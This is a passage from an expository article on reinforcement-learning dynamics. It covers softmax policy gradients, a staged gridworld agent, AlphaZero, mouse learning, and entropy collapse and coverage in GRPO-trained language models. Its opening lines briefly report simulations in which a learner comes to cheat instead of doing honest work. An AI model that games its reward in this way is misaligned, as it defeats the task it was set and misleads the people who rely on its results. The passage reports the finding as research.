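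Sampling makes the outcome less predictable. In Geodesic's simulations, starting points that led to honest work under exact updates sometimes led to cheating under sampled updates, because the run had sampled a cheat or two early on. Cheating therefore had to be rarer at the start than the exact calculation would suggest before anyone could be confident of an honest result.

Geodesic calls its examples intuition pumps and states that they don't prove language models will behave the same way. The examples use three actions and a single task, and it is unclear how far the results depend on the softmax. Real training also has shared parameters, which in the ten-action example were enough to turn a neighbour's early loss into a gain.

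A different update could remove the head start for common actions, but it might introduce a worse problem. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studies the *natural policy gradient*, which on average raises each score by the action's reward, regardless of the action's probability. With exact updates, it finds the best action much faster than the softmax gradient. With sampling, however, the learner has to divide the reward by the action's probability to compensate for rarely trying some actions.

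For example, suppose three actions each have probability 1/3, and the learner first tries one that gives a reward of 0.8, while another would give 1. At a learning rate of 1, the score of the action it tried rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which raises its probability from 33% to 85%. The learner will probably try that action again, which will raise its score further. Mei and colleagues prove that such a learner has some probability of settling permanently on a worse action, which they blame on a "vicious circle" between sampling and updating. Although the ordinary softmax gradient favours actions that are already common, it approaches the best reward even with sampling. Their proof covers a single situation with noise-free rewards and sets no limit on training time.

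### Recovering an action that has become rare

The time can be very long if the rewards change after the policy has narrowed. Hennes and colleagues show this with a coin game in which the learner wins 1 if its coin matches its opponent's and loses 1 if it doesn't match or if the learner forfeits. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. To rule out bad luck in sampling, they let the learner see what every action would have earned in each round.

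Suppose that when the opponent switches, the learner plays heads with probability 0.98 and tails and forfeit with probability 0.01 each. Tails now earns 1 and the others lose 1, so the average reward is −0.98. Tails has a large advantage, 1.98, but the update multiplies it by the probability of tails, 0.01. Heads has a probability of nearly 1, but its advantage is only −0.02 because its own reward makes up most of the average. The gap between the scores of heads and tails closes by about 0.04 per unit of learning rate.

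A rule called Hedge, which adds each action's payoff to its score, would close the gap by 2, about 50 times as fast. In Hennes and colleagues' game, Hedge's total shortfall against the best fixed choice stayed constant as the game got longer, while the softmax learner's grew in proportion to the game's length, even when they tuned its learning rate for each length.

### Comparison with the Rescorla–Wagner rule

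The policy gradient and the Rescorla–Wagner rule both learn from the difference between a reward and some expectation, and both can give credit to a useless neighbour and later take it away. But a Rescorla–Wagner strength is a prediction of reward, while a policy-gradient score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

If four levers each give a reward of 1 every time, a learner that applies the Rescorla–Wagner rule to each lever learns to predict 1 for all of them. A policy-gradient learner has an average reward of 1 from the start, so no lever has an advantage and it learns nothing. If only one lever gives a reward, the Rescorla–Wagner prediction for that lever rises to 1 and stops. The policy-gradient learner's score for it keeps rising, but ever more slowly, because the lever's probability never quite reaches 1.

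The two rules also compare the reward with different expectations: the Rescorla–Wagner rule uses the summed prediction of the cues that are present, while the policy gradient uses the policy's average reward across all its actions. A learner has to estimate that average, and if it does so by moving its estimate slightly towards each new reward, it is applying the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a single cue. Engineers often combine the two in systems where one part learns to predict reward and another uses the prediction errors to change the policy.

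In the light-and-tone example, an animal would respond less to the tone only after the tone's strength had fallen, but N can become rarer even while its score is rising, if T's score rises faster. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has no competition of this kind, because it doesn't require the strengths of different cues to add up to a fixed total.

As for things the learner hasn't tried, the Rescorla–Wagner rule leaves the strength of an absent cue alone. A policy-gradient learner adjusts every score after every attempt. In the ten-action example with the shared parameter, a single rewarded T raises N's probability by about 0.05 per unit of learning rate, although the learner has never tried N. With separate parameters, the same reward would lower it. (A new stimulus can gain strength under the Rescorla–Wagner rule too, if it has features in common with the trained one.)

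The Rescorla–Wagner rule and the policy gradient differ most clearly in extinction, when every reward stops. A Rescorla–Wagner prediction then falls towards zero, so a learner that chooses by predicted reward varies its behaviour more, as Antonitis's rats did. Under a policy gradient, all actions now earn zero, so the average update is zero and the policy only drifts at random with the actions sampled. This holds even while the learner's estimate of its average reward is still too high. Suppose that estimate is still 0.9 and one action has probability 0.97. On the 97% of attempts that choose this action, the update lowers its score by 0.9 × 0.03, and on the other 3% the update raises its score by 0.9 × 0.97, so the average change is exactly zero. The basic policy gradient can therefore explain why responses become less varied under reward, but not why they become more varied again when reward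 stops.

Fits to animals' behaviour don't consistently favour either rule. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compared the two on nine mice that were learning to collect a reward shortly after a cue. A policy-gradient rule fitted their behaviour significantly better than a prediction-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters, even though the task was classical conditioning, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule was meant to explain. This result counts against only one prediction-learning model, and others might have fitted better.

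In *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala*, by contrast, the model that best fitted the animals' choices did learn predictions, and chose between two objects by a softmax of their predicted values. Unlike the standard rule, it also updated the predicted value of the object the animal had not chosen, in the opposite direction. This made sense because the rewards for the two objects switched from time to time, so a poor result from one was evidence in favour of the other.

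## A gridworld agent that learns a direction before a goal

The ten-action policy always faced the same situation, so only its responses could become more specific. An agent that moves around a grid also has to learn which action suits which position. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent to find a piece of cheese. It first learned to head up and left, wherever the cheese was. It kept doing this for hundreds of updates, then changed fairly quickly to a policy that used the cheese's position.

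### The grid and the training

The agent, which the researchers call the mouse, moves around an open square of 11 by 11 cells with a wall around the outside. At each step it goes up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it is. It starts each rollout in a random cell. In some rollouts the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be in any cell. The share of the second kind is α, so at α = 0.6 about 40% of rollouts have the cheese in the corner. (A figure caption in the paper gives about a third for this setting, which doesn't match.)

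Reaching the cheese on step T earns a reward of γ^(T−1), where γ is the *discount rate*, which makes later rewards worth less. With γ = 0.98, cheese on the first step is worth 1 and cheese on the tenth is worth 0.83. If the mouse never reaches the cheese during a rollout, it earns nothing.

A neural network receives the whole grid as an image and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which makes the actions in a rollout more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Each update used 9,600 copies of the grid running in parallel, and a full run had about 8,100 updates. The mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible combinations of positions, so the researchers could calculate each policy's regret exactly.

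### Four ways of moving

The untrained agent moves at random. Elliott and colleagues then distinguish these phases:

- **Phase 1:** In every cell, the mouse goes up half the time and left half the time.
- **Phase 2a:** It takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, so it no longer wastes moves on the wall. It still ignores the cheese.
- **Phase 2b:** It heads for the corner but goes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way. Directly below the cheese it always goes up, and directly to the right of the cheese it always goes left.
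- **Phase 3:** It takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever that is.

The agent's long plateaus are in phases 1 and 2b. In phase 1 it has already narrowed its responses from four effective actions to two, but they are not yet stimulus-specific, because it behaves the same way everywhere. By phase 2b, its moves depend on the wall and the cheese. In phase 3 the agent also moves down and right again, which it had almost stopped doing. Its behaviour in each position is as specific as before, but it uses more actions across the whole grid.

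The phase 2b policy can be quite successful. In 29% of cases where the cheese is in a random cell, the mouse can reach it by going only up and left. Across all rollouts at α = 0.6, including those with the cheese in the corner, a mouse that follows this policy perfectly finds the cheese 57.5% of the time. With γ = 0.98, its average discounted reward is 0.49 per rollout and the best possible is 0.86, so its regret is 0.37.

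### What makes a phase worth leaving

Wasted steps reduce the reward more when the discount rate γ is lower. For example, a mouse against the top wall, five cells to the right of cheese in the corner, reaches the cheese in five steps in phase 2. In phase 1, half its moves go into the wall, so it needs ten steps on average. At γ = 0.97, the direct route raises its average discounted reward from 0.76 to 0.89. At γ = 0.99, it raises the average only from 0.91 to 0.96.

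The distribution of the cheese matters most for leaving phase 2b. If the cheese is usually in the corner, an agent that always ends up there loses little reward. With γ = 0.98, the regret of a perfect phase 2b policy is 0.25 at α = 0.4 and 0.44 at α = 0.7. At α = 0 that policy has no regret, and the agent learns only to go to the corner. At α = 1 nothing favours the corner, and the agent doesn't go through the up-and-left phases.

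Elliott and colleagues trained about 25 agents at each of twelve settings, with α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ from 0.97 to 0.99. All of them entered phase 1 early. As the incentives suggest, agents with a higher discount rate took longer to reach phase 2b. The researchers' fitted formula gives about 740 updates at γ = 0.97 and 990 at γ = 0.98, both with α = 0.6. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, the agents went directly from phase 1 to phase 3.

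The effect of α is harder to explain with incentives. The researchers argue that scattering the cheese more widely should give the agent more reason to leave phase 1. But in their fitted formula, raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 delays phase 2b from about 850 updates to 990.

### Measuring the complexity of a policy

The researchers also wanted to know whether later policies were more complex. Their measure, the *local learning coefficient* or λ, describes how precisely the network's parameters have to be set. The nearby parameter settings whose regret is within a small tolerance of the current setting's regret form a region, and halving the tolerance divides the volume of that region by about 2^λ. If regret grows with the square of the error in one parameter and does not depend on the others, λ is 1/2. Each further parameter that affects regret in the same way adds another 1/2. A low λ therefore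 means that many nearby settings give an almost equally good policy.

To estimate λ, Elliott and colleagues kept making small random changes to a trained network while pulling it back towards its starting point, and recorded how much its regret rose on average. At their settings, an average rise of 0.03 gives an estimate of 30. They did this for 25 agents with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, a combination they chose because it gave the largest share of runs with both transitions:

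| Phase | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation between estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5 | 6.4 |
| 2b | 125.5 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 328.3 | 84.7 |

Regret dropped sharply at each transition and the estimate of λ jumped, a pattern that the researchers call "opposing staircases".

A policy that earns more reward can also lose more when it is perturbed, so part of the rise in λ could simply reflect the fall in regret. In the 23 runs that went through all three phases, the researchers found that λ was not a linear function of regret, though the relationship could still be nonlinear. They also estimated λ using only rollouts with the cheese in the corner, where regret is zero in both phases 2b and 3. This estimate still often spiked or changed direction when the agent entered phase 3, which suggests that λ can reflect changes that don't show up in regret. However, these estimates varied much more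 from run to run.

Complexity also fell during parts of training. In every run, λ fell gradually during phase 3, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. The researchers describe a similar fall in the second half of phase 2. They think the network was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy, which would not be visible in the mouse's movements.

### Why a worse policy might be preferred at first

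The researchers' explanation comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for *Bayesian* learners. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible settings of its parameters and moves that probability towards the settings that do better on the data so far. A region of settings can hold a lot of probability because its policies are good, or because it contains a large volume of nearly equivalent settings.

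Elliott and colleagues extend the theory to learning from reward. After n rollouts, the balance for a region around a policy with regret G and complexity λ is approximately

F = nG + λ ln n,

and the learner puts most of its probability where F is lowest. Every rollout adds the full regret to F, while the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of n. A simple policy can therefore win early on in spite of its regret, but a better one overtakes it given enough data.

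Take two policies whose complexities differ by 30 and whose regrets differ by 0.1. The better policy saves 0.1n in regret and pays 30 ln n for its complexity:

| Rollouts, n | Saving from lower regret | Cost of greater complexity | Policy with more probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 207 | Simpler |
| 2,000 | 200 | 228 | Simpler |
| 2,300 | 230 | 232 | Nearly even |
| 2,600 | 260 | 236 | Better |
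| 5,000 | 500 | 256 | Better |

The switch happens where the two columns are equal, which is when n/ln n equals the complexity gap divided by the regret gap. Here this ratio is 30/0.1 = 300, so n is about 2,300.

The switch is also abrupt, because a region's probability is proportional to exp(−F). At 2,000 rollouts, F is 28 lower for the simpler policy, which makes it more than a trillion times as probable as the better one. By 2,600 rollouts, the better policy is tens of billions of times as probable as the simpler one.

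### From Bayesian inference to gradient training

Elliott and colleagues prove their formula for the Bayesian learner under certain conditions. One is that no possible rollout earns more than the best average reward available from its starting position, which holds in the grid because the outcome of each move is fixed. Policies that are the best only among their neighbours need an extra condition, which the theory doesn't guarantee. An early plateau would count as such a policy under the theory.

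The researchers have no such proof for gradient training. REINFORCE keeps one setting of the parameters and adjusts it step by step, without comparing it with distant alternatives. The researchers call the exact relationship between Bayesian learning and gradient training an open challenge. They used the Bayesian theory to predict that regret would drop suddenly during gradient training and that λ would rise at those drops, and both predictions were correct.

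The theory and the experiment don't agree on timing, however. Between phases 2b and 3, the complexity gap is about 203 and the regret gap about 0.37. Taken literally, the formula puts the switch at around 4,600 rollouts, fewer than the agent uses in its first update. In the illustrated run, the agent still wasn't heading straight for the cheese after 2,000 updates. The theory allows a constant that scales the regret, and a small enough value would delay the switch, but researchers would have to choose it to fit the result.

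A plateau could also occur because policy-gradient training is slow to bring back rare actions, and by phase 2b the mouse hardly ever goes down or right. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from a preference for simple policies, and both may contribute.

Elliott and colleagues argue that a later policy can differ in kind from earlier ones, and that a simpler policy can make it harder to learn. The usual view is that training refines and adds to earlier policies. The gridworld results seem to fit each view in part. Phase 2b keeps the moves of phase 1 and makes them depend on more things, but phase 3 needs moves that the earlier policies had dropped. If training stops before phase 3, the agent goes to the corner when its designer wanted it to go to the cheese.

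### Flat rewards while the policy improves

Stages in a reward curve don't always mean stages in the policy. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, study a model simple enough to solve with equations. The learner is a very small network that makes a series of yes-or-no choices. A second network, which the learner can't see, defines the right answer to each. The learner gets a reward only at the end, and in one version it has to get all 12 choices right to earn it.

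If a learner gets each choice right with the same probability, its chance of a reward is that probability multiplied by itself 12 times:

| Each choice correct | Rollouts that earn the reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |

A learner that improves steadily from 50% to 70% would still seem to be on a plateau, and one that improves from 80% to 95% would seem to have made a breakthrough. Early learning in such a task really is slow, too, because a learner that almost never succeeds has little to learn from.

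In the grid, the researchers avoided this problem by also measuring how far the policy was from each phase's ideal, and it did stay close to phase 1 for a long time. (They counted an agent as being in a phase if it was within 15% of the maximum possible distance. Stricter limits give somewhat different dates for the transitions, and below 5% no run shows any phase at all.)

Patel and colleagues also find that penalties for failure can leave their learner stuck at a suboptimal policy, and can slow learning even before that happens. A stricter criterion for reward slows learning but eventually gives a more accurate policy, much as it does in animal training when the trainer avoids extinction. They saw the same trade-off in agents that learned two video games from the screen. But the solvable model lacks a central feature of the gridworld, where the learner's choices affect what it sees next.

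### Stages in learning chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) took many versions of its neural network, saved at different points in training, and tested whether a simple formula could detect human chess concepts from the activity in each layer.

Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluation of a position depended mainly on material, meaning which pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important only much later. Like the gridworld agent, the network learned a crude rule that applies almost everywhere before it learned rules that depend on the details of a position. Many concepts became readable from the network at about the same point early in training, when its choice of moves was changing rapidly. A second training run developed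 very similarly.

AlphaZero's range of openings also narrowed. It started with no preference among the possible first moves and stopped playing many of them as it trained. Human players, by contrast, nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares in the oldest recorded games, and came to accept a wider range of first moves over the centuries.

This is evidence for stages but not for the theory about complexity, because McGrath and colleagues did not measure λ. They also caution that their method finds correlations, so a network might contain information about king safety without using it to choose moves. The human concepts they tested don't cover everything AlphaZero learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used AlphaZero's training history to pick out complex positions and found concepts in them that are new to human chess. Four leading grandmasters then studied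 these concepts.

### Mice that start with a favourite side

Tang and colleagues' mice refined a single movement gradually, but mice can also learn in stages when they have to use a signal. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) showed mice a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen. A mouse got a drop of water if it turned a wheel in the direction that brought the pattern to the centre. The researchers kept the task the same from the first day, so any stages came from the mice, not the training schedule. Of 40 mice, 30 reached 70% accuracy, typically after 19 days.

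At first the mice's accuracy stayed at chance, but they responded faster and faster, and many increasingly favoured one side. Like the agent in phase 1, they narrowed their responses before the pattern affected their choices.

Later the mice began to use the pattern, but in different ways. Some learned how to respond to it on either side. Others learned to respond to it on only one side, for example by choosing right when the pattern was on the right and left otherwise. This works just as well, because a pattern that isn't on the right must be on the left. The two groups reached similar accuracy. A mouse's early habit predicted its strategy weeks later. Mice that had favoured the right tended to learn about the right-hand pattern, and the most one-sided of them then made left their default choice.

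Liebana and colleagues explain this with a neural network that learns to predict the reward for each choice. Suppose it chooses right nearly every time. It gets a reward on about half the trials, always when the pattern is on the right, so it learns to connect that pattern with choosing right. It had already learned a general expectation of reward for choosing right, based on everything that stays the same between trials. That expectation now makes it predict too much reward, so the expectation weakens, just as the box lost strength to the tone under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. When there is no pattern on the right, the network now predicts less reward for choosing right, so it tries left and gets a reward.

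The network needs at least two layers of adjustable connections to reproduce the one-sided mice and the long start at chance. Two layers in a row can cause a plateau by themselves. Suppose a prediction is the product of two weights that both start at 0.01, and the correct prediction is 1. Each weight changes in proportion to the error times the other weight, so at first both hardly move. If a single weight would take 0.1 units of time to reach 10% of the correct prediction and 2.3 to reach 90%, the product takes 3.5 units to reach 10%, then only 2.2 more to reach 90%.

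The starting point in this example is close to a *saddle point*, a parameter setting where the average update is zero but some small changes lead to something better. In Liebana and colleagues' model, a series of saddle points corresponds to the strategies the mice went through. Learning slows near each one, and the first ones a run approaches influence which ones it approaches later. Such plateaus can occur without a preference for simplicity. In Elliott and colleagues' theory, by contrast, the learner stays on a plateau because its policy is the best among similar policies.

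The model's success depends partly on its connections, since a version with every input connected to every hidden unit did not match the mice. Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, instead trace the differences between mice to dopamine cells that already respond to visual stimuli before training. Liebana and colleagues found no dopamine response to the pattern on the first day in the part of the striatum they studied, but the two teams may have recorded different cells.

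Dopamine experiments suggest that the early and late stages depend on different signals. The researchers suppressed dopamine release in the upper outer part of the striatum in five mice throughout training. These mice still came to favour a side and respond faster, but their accuracy stayed near 50% and they did not learn to use the pattern.

In another five mice that had learned about only one side, the researchers triggered dopamine after wrong choices. This made the mice less accurate when the pattern was on the side they had learned about, but not when it was on the other side. Giving them water after wrong choices changed their behaviour on every kind of trial. The dopamine signal therefore seems to assign credit only to the stimuli that a mouse's current strategy uses, which could help to keep the mouse relying on one side.

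The mice that never learned the task had early side preferences, like the mice that did. In the model, failed runs stayed near one of the first saddle points, where the network chooses the same side almost every time. A mouse that does this still gets water on about half its trials.

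## Language models trained on mathematics: accuracy gained, variety lost

A language model learns from huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, and it can often solve a mathematics problem in several ways, though not on every attempt. It therefore has more variety to lose than a mouse that can turn a wheel in only two directions. Reinforcement learning makes the model's correct answers much more common, but it also makes its answers more alike. Researchers disagree about how much of the lost variety was worth keeping.

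### One round of training with GRPO

Many of these experiments use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a policy-gradient method from 2024. An answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the policy's average, and GRPO estimates that average by having the model answer the same problem several times. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, used rounds like this one:

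1. The model writes eight answers to each of 512 problems.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. For each problem, the training code subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The code adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
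5. After a small number of adjustments, the changed model answers a new batch of problems.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. Other groups work out like this:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
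| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, but only if the model produces it during training. Suppose a model can solve a problem only with an unusual method, which it uses on 1% of attempts. A group of eight answers will include that method about 8% of the time. In the other 92% of groups, every answer is wrong, so the problem doesn't change the model. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing parameters that the unusual method depends on.

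GRPO also limits how much one batch can change the model, which is called *clipping*. With the usual setting of 0.2, the training objective doesn't improve further from raising a rewarded token's probability above 1.2 times its value when the model wrote the answer, or from lowering a penalised token's probability below 0.8 times that value. A rewarded token with a probability of 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012. For a rewarded token at 0.90, the limit would be 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits how far it can rise.

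### The early fall in entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding. They used GRPO and three other algorithms, and did nothing to keep entropy up. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Researchers call this fall in entropy *entropy collapse*, and it leaves the model nearly certain of every token and hardly able to explore.

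Averaged over the 11 models, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps produced 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the total gain in accuracy. By step 800, both figures were above 90%. The 73% is a share of the total fall, not of the starting entropy. For example, a run that finished with 5% of its starting entropy would have lost 69% of its starting entropy by step 200.

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve linked the two quantities:

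R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and type of task. Since exp(H) is the effective number of tokens the model chooses between, accuracy rises in a straight line as that number falls. When only one token is left, exp(H) is 1 and accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a.

For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy is 34% at an entropy of 0.6 and 46% at an entropy of 0.2. Reducing entropy to zero would raise accuracy only to 50%.

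Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models, a family of open models from Alibaba, and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps. The typical error was about one percentage point. For one Qwen2.5 model, three algorithms gave the same curve, which suggests that the curve's constants depend more on the model and its training data than on the algorithm.

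### Accuracy without the fall

The curve doesn't show that a model has to lose entropy to gain accuracy, though Cui and colleagues describe this as trading one for the other. If one quantity falls steadily during a run while another rises steadily, some smooth curve will link them whatever the cause.

A more direct test is to stop entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still improves. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* describes this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers measured the model's entropy before training and added a reward for variety whenever entropy dropped below that level. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and stayed close to its starting level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the extra reward.

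The paper also reports rank correlations between entropy and accuracy. A rank correlation is −1 if one quantity always falls when the other rises, as Cui and colleagues' curve implies for a single run. The correlation was −0.89 on a coding test, but it ranged from −0.15 to 0.42 on five mathematics tests and was 0.63 on a test of following instructions. Cui and colleagues had cautioned that their curve might not be universal, since other teams had seen different patterns with other models or with training on answers from another source.

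Their ceiling is therefore best understood as a forecast for a training run without intervention. It doesn't show how good the model could become with a different training method.

As entropy fell during GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right, a problem that accuracy doesn't measure. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. The problem was worse in runs where entropy fell further.

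### One attempt and many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt, or pass@1, can rise while the model becomes unable to solve some problems. To detect this, researchers sample many answers to each problem and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a model gets a problem right with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k for that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Imagine a base model that is right 5% of the time on every problem. With 64 attempts, it fails completely with probability 0.95^64, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is 96%. Now suppose that training makes the model right 90% of the time on half of the problems and never right on the rest:

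| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate as the base model on one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts. Most users would prefer the trained model, since they want one good answer and may be unable to tell which of 64 answers is right. But further training can only reward solutions that the model sometimes produces, so the model may not relearn how to solve the problems it has stopped solving.

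### The dispute over coverage

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every set of problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. They also followed models through training and found that pass@256 fell while pass@1 rose.

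The base model's advantage over many attempts doesn't seem to come from guessing final answers. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest school-level problems each model could solve, those it got right on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25, though these samples are small.

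They also found that the trained models' reasoning was already within the range the base models produced, and concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely but adds no fundamentally new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

*Coverage*, the share of problems a model can solve at least sometimes, depends on how many attempts count as realistic. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but their base models needed at most about a thousand.

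The longest run offered as a reply is NVIDIA's, described in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic puzzles. It restarted training several times with new settings, whenever progress stalled or performance got worse. Pass@1 rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. This is good evidence that a run can keep improving long after the point where Cui and colleagues' runs levelled off.

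It doesn't settle the question of coverage, though, because pass@1 can rise even if Yue and colleagues' claim is true. The trained model in the table above gained 40 points at one attempt but lost 46 points at 64 attempts. NVIDIA's starting model had also learned from a stronger model by distillation, so it may have had more solutions to build on than an ordinary base model.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 than the base model's across three model families. Its method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate the new patterns. But the teacher may account for the higher pass@256, in which case the result would agree with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

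Cui and colleagues accept that runs with collapsing entropy have a ceiling, but they attribute it to the collapse and not to reinforcement learning itself. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* gives this some support. Entropy was a poor guide to single-attempt accuracy in mathematics, but it correlated positively with pass@64 on all five tests, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.59. Ordinary RLVR seems to narrow coverage, but nobody has shown that this narrowing is unavoidable.

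### What kind of variety disappears

A model can become less varied by making fewer kinds of mistake, by settling on one wording for each solution, or by giving up some of its methods. Only the last of these is likely to reduce its coverage. Yu and colleagues separate the three with an exact formula. If p is the probability of a right answer,

H(answer) = H(right or wrong) + p × H(right answers) + (1 − p) × H(wrong answers).

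The entropy of the right answers then divides further:

H(right answers) = H(method) + average H(wording, given the method).

(The full version also has a term for right answers that rest on faulty reasoning.)

Suppose that a model asked for 15% of 80 has 16 equally likely answers. Eight are wrong, four multiply by 0.15 in different words, and four take a tenth and add half as much again, also in different words. The table shows three policies that training could produce:

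| Policy | Right answers | Methods | Wordings of each method | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.77 |
| Mistakes gone | 100% | 2 | 4 | 2.08 |
| Mistakes and extra wordings gone | 100% | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Mistakes, one method and some wordings gone | 100% | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |

The last two policies have the same accuracy and entropy, but one has lost a method that could be useful on another problem.

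Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using GRPO and five variants of it. In all 12 of the final models they show, wrong answers had a higher average entropy per token than right ones. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same problems, the difference remained in every model and was statistically clear in 10 of the 12, so it did not arise only because models fail on harder problems.

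Average entropy can fall simply because a model makes fewer mistakes. If wrong answers have an entropy of 0.4 per token and right answers 0.2, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% lowers the average from 0.34 to 0.24, even though the model is no more predictable within either kind of answer.

Some methods also disappeared. Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by core strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, in the same way as the effective number of actions. Trained models kept between 84% and 99.9% of the base model's effective number. For comparison, the policy-gradient model that came to prefer multiplying by 0.15 kept 83%, falling from 1.89 effective methods to 1.57 as the ratio between its methods went from 2:1 to 5:1.

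Models that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but the comparison covered only six trained models of the smaller size and five of the larger, and most of the differences were slight. The small base model had a pass@64 of 92.8%, and four of its six trained versions scored between 93.0% and 93.6%, which is at most four more problems out of 500. The clear exception was a variant called GTPO, which kept the fewest strategies and whose pass@64 fell to 85.6%. Sixty-four attempts may also be too few to reveal a loss of coverage, since Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake their trained versions.

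GTPO also shows why overall entropy is hard to interpret. It drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the small model's accuracy on MATH500 still rose from 48.6% to 61.0%, slightly below the 63.8% that ordinary GRPO achieved. Testing a single attempt would have shown little sign of the lost strategies.

These results come from one training run per method, on two sizes of model from a single family. Another run might well rank the methods differently. Yu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the reasoning was valid, and could compare strategies on only some of the problems. They defined the entropy among wordings of the same solution but did not measure it, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the lost variety was harmless rewording.

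### Predicting entropy and predicting accuracy

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the covariance formula predicted the size of entropy changes as well as their direction, with a typical error of 13%.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports weak correlations between entropy and test scores, which count against Cui and colleagues' curve. Yu and colleagues likewise found that ranking their models by entropy did not put them in order of accuracy. The weak correlations do not contradict the covariance formula, which predicts how entropy will respond to a change in the model's token scores and does not predict accuracy.

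Measurements by Cui and colleagues help explain why entropy falls fastest early in training. The covariance was large at first, then settled at a lower but still positive level. It was also higher on easy problems than on hard ones. The model's most likely answers to easy problems are mostly right, so reward makes them even more likely. On hard problems, its most likely answers are often wrong, and penalising them does less to concentrate the policy.

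### Entropy bonuses

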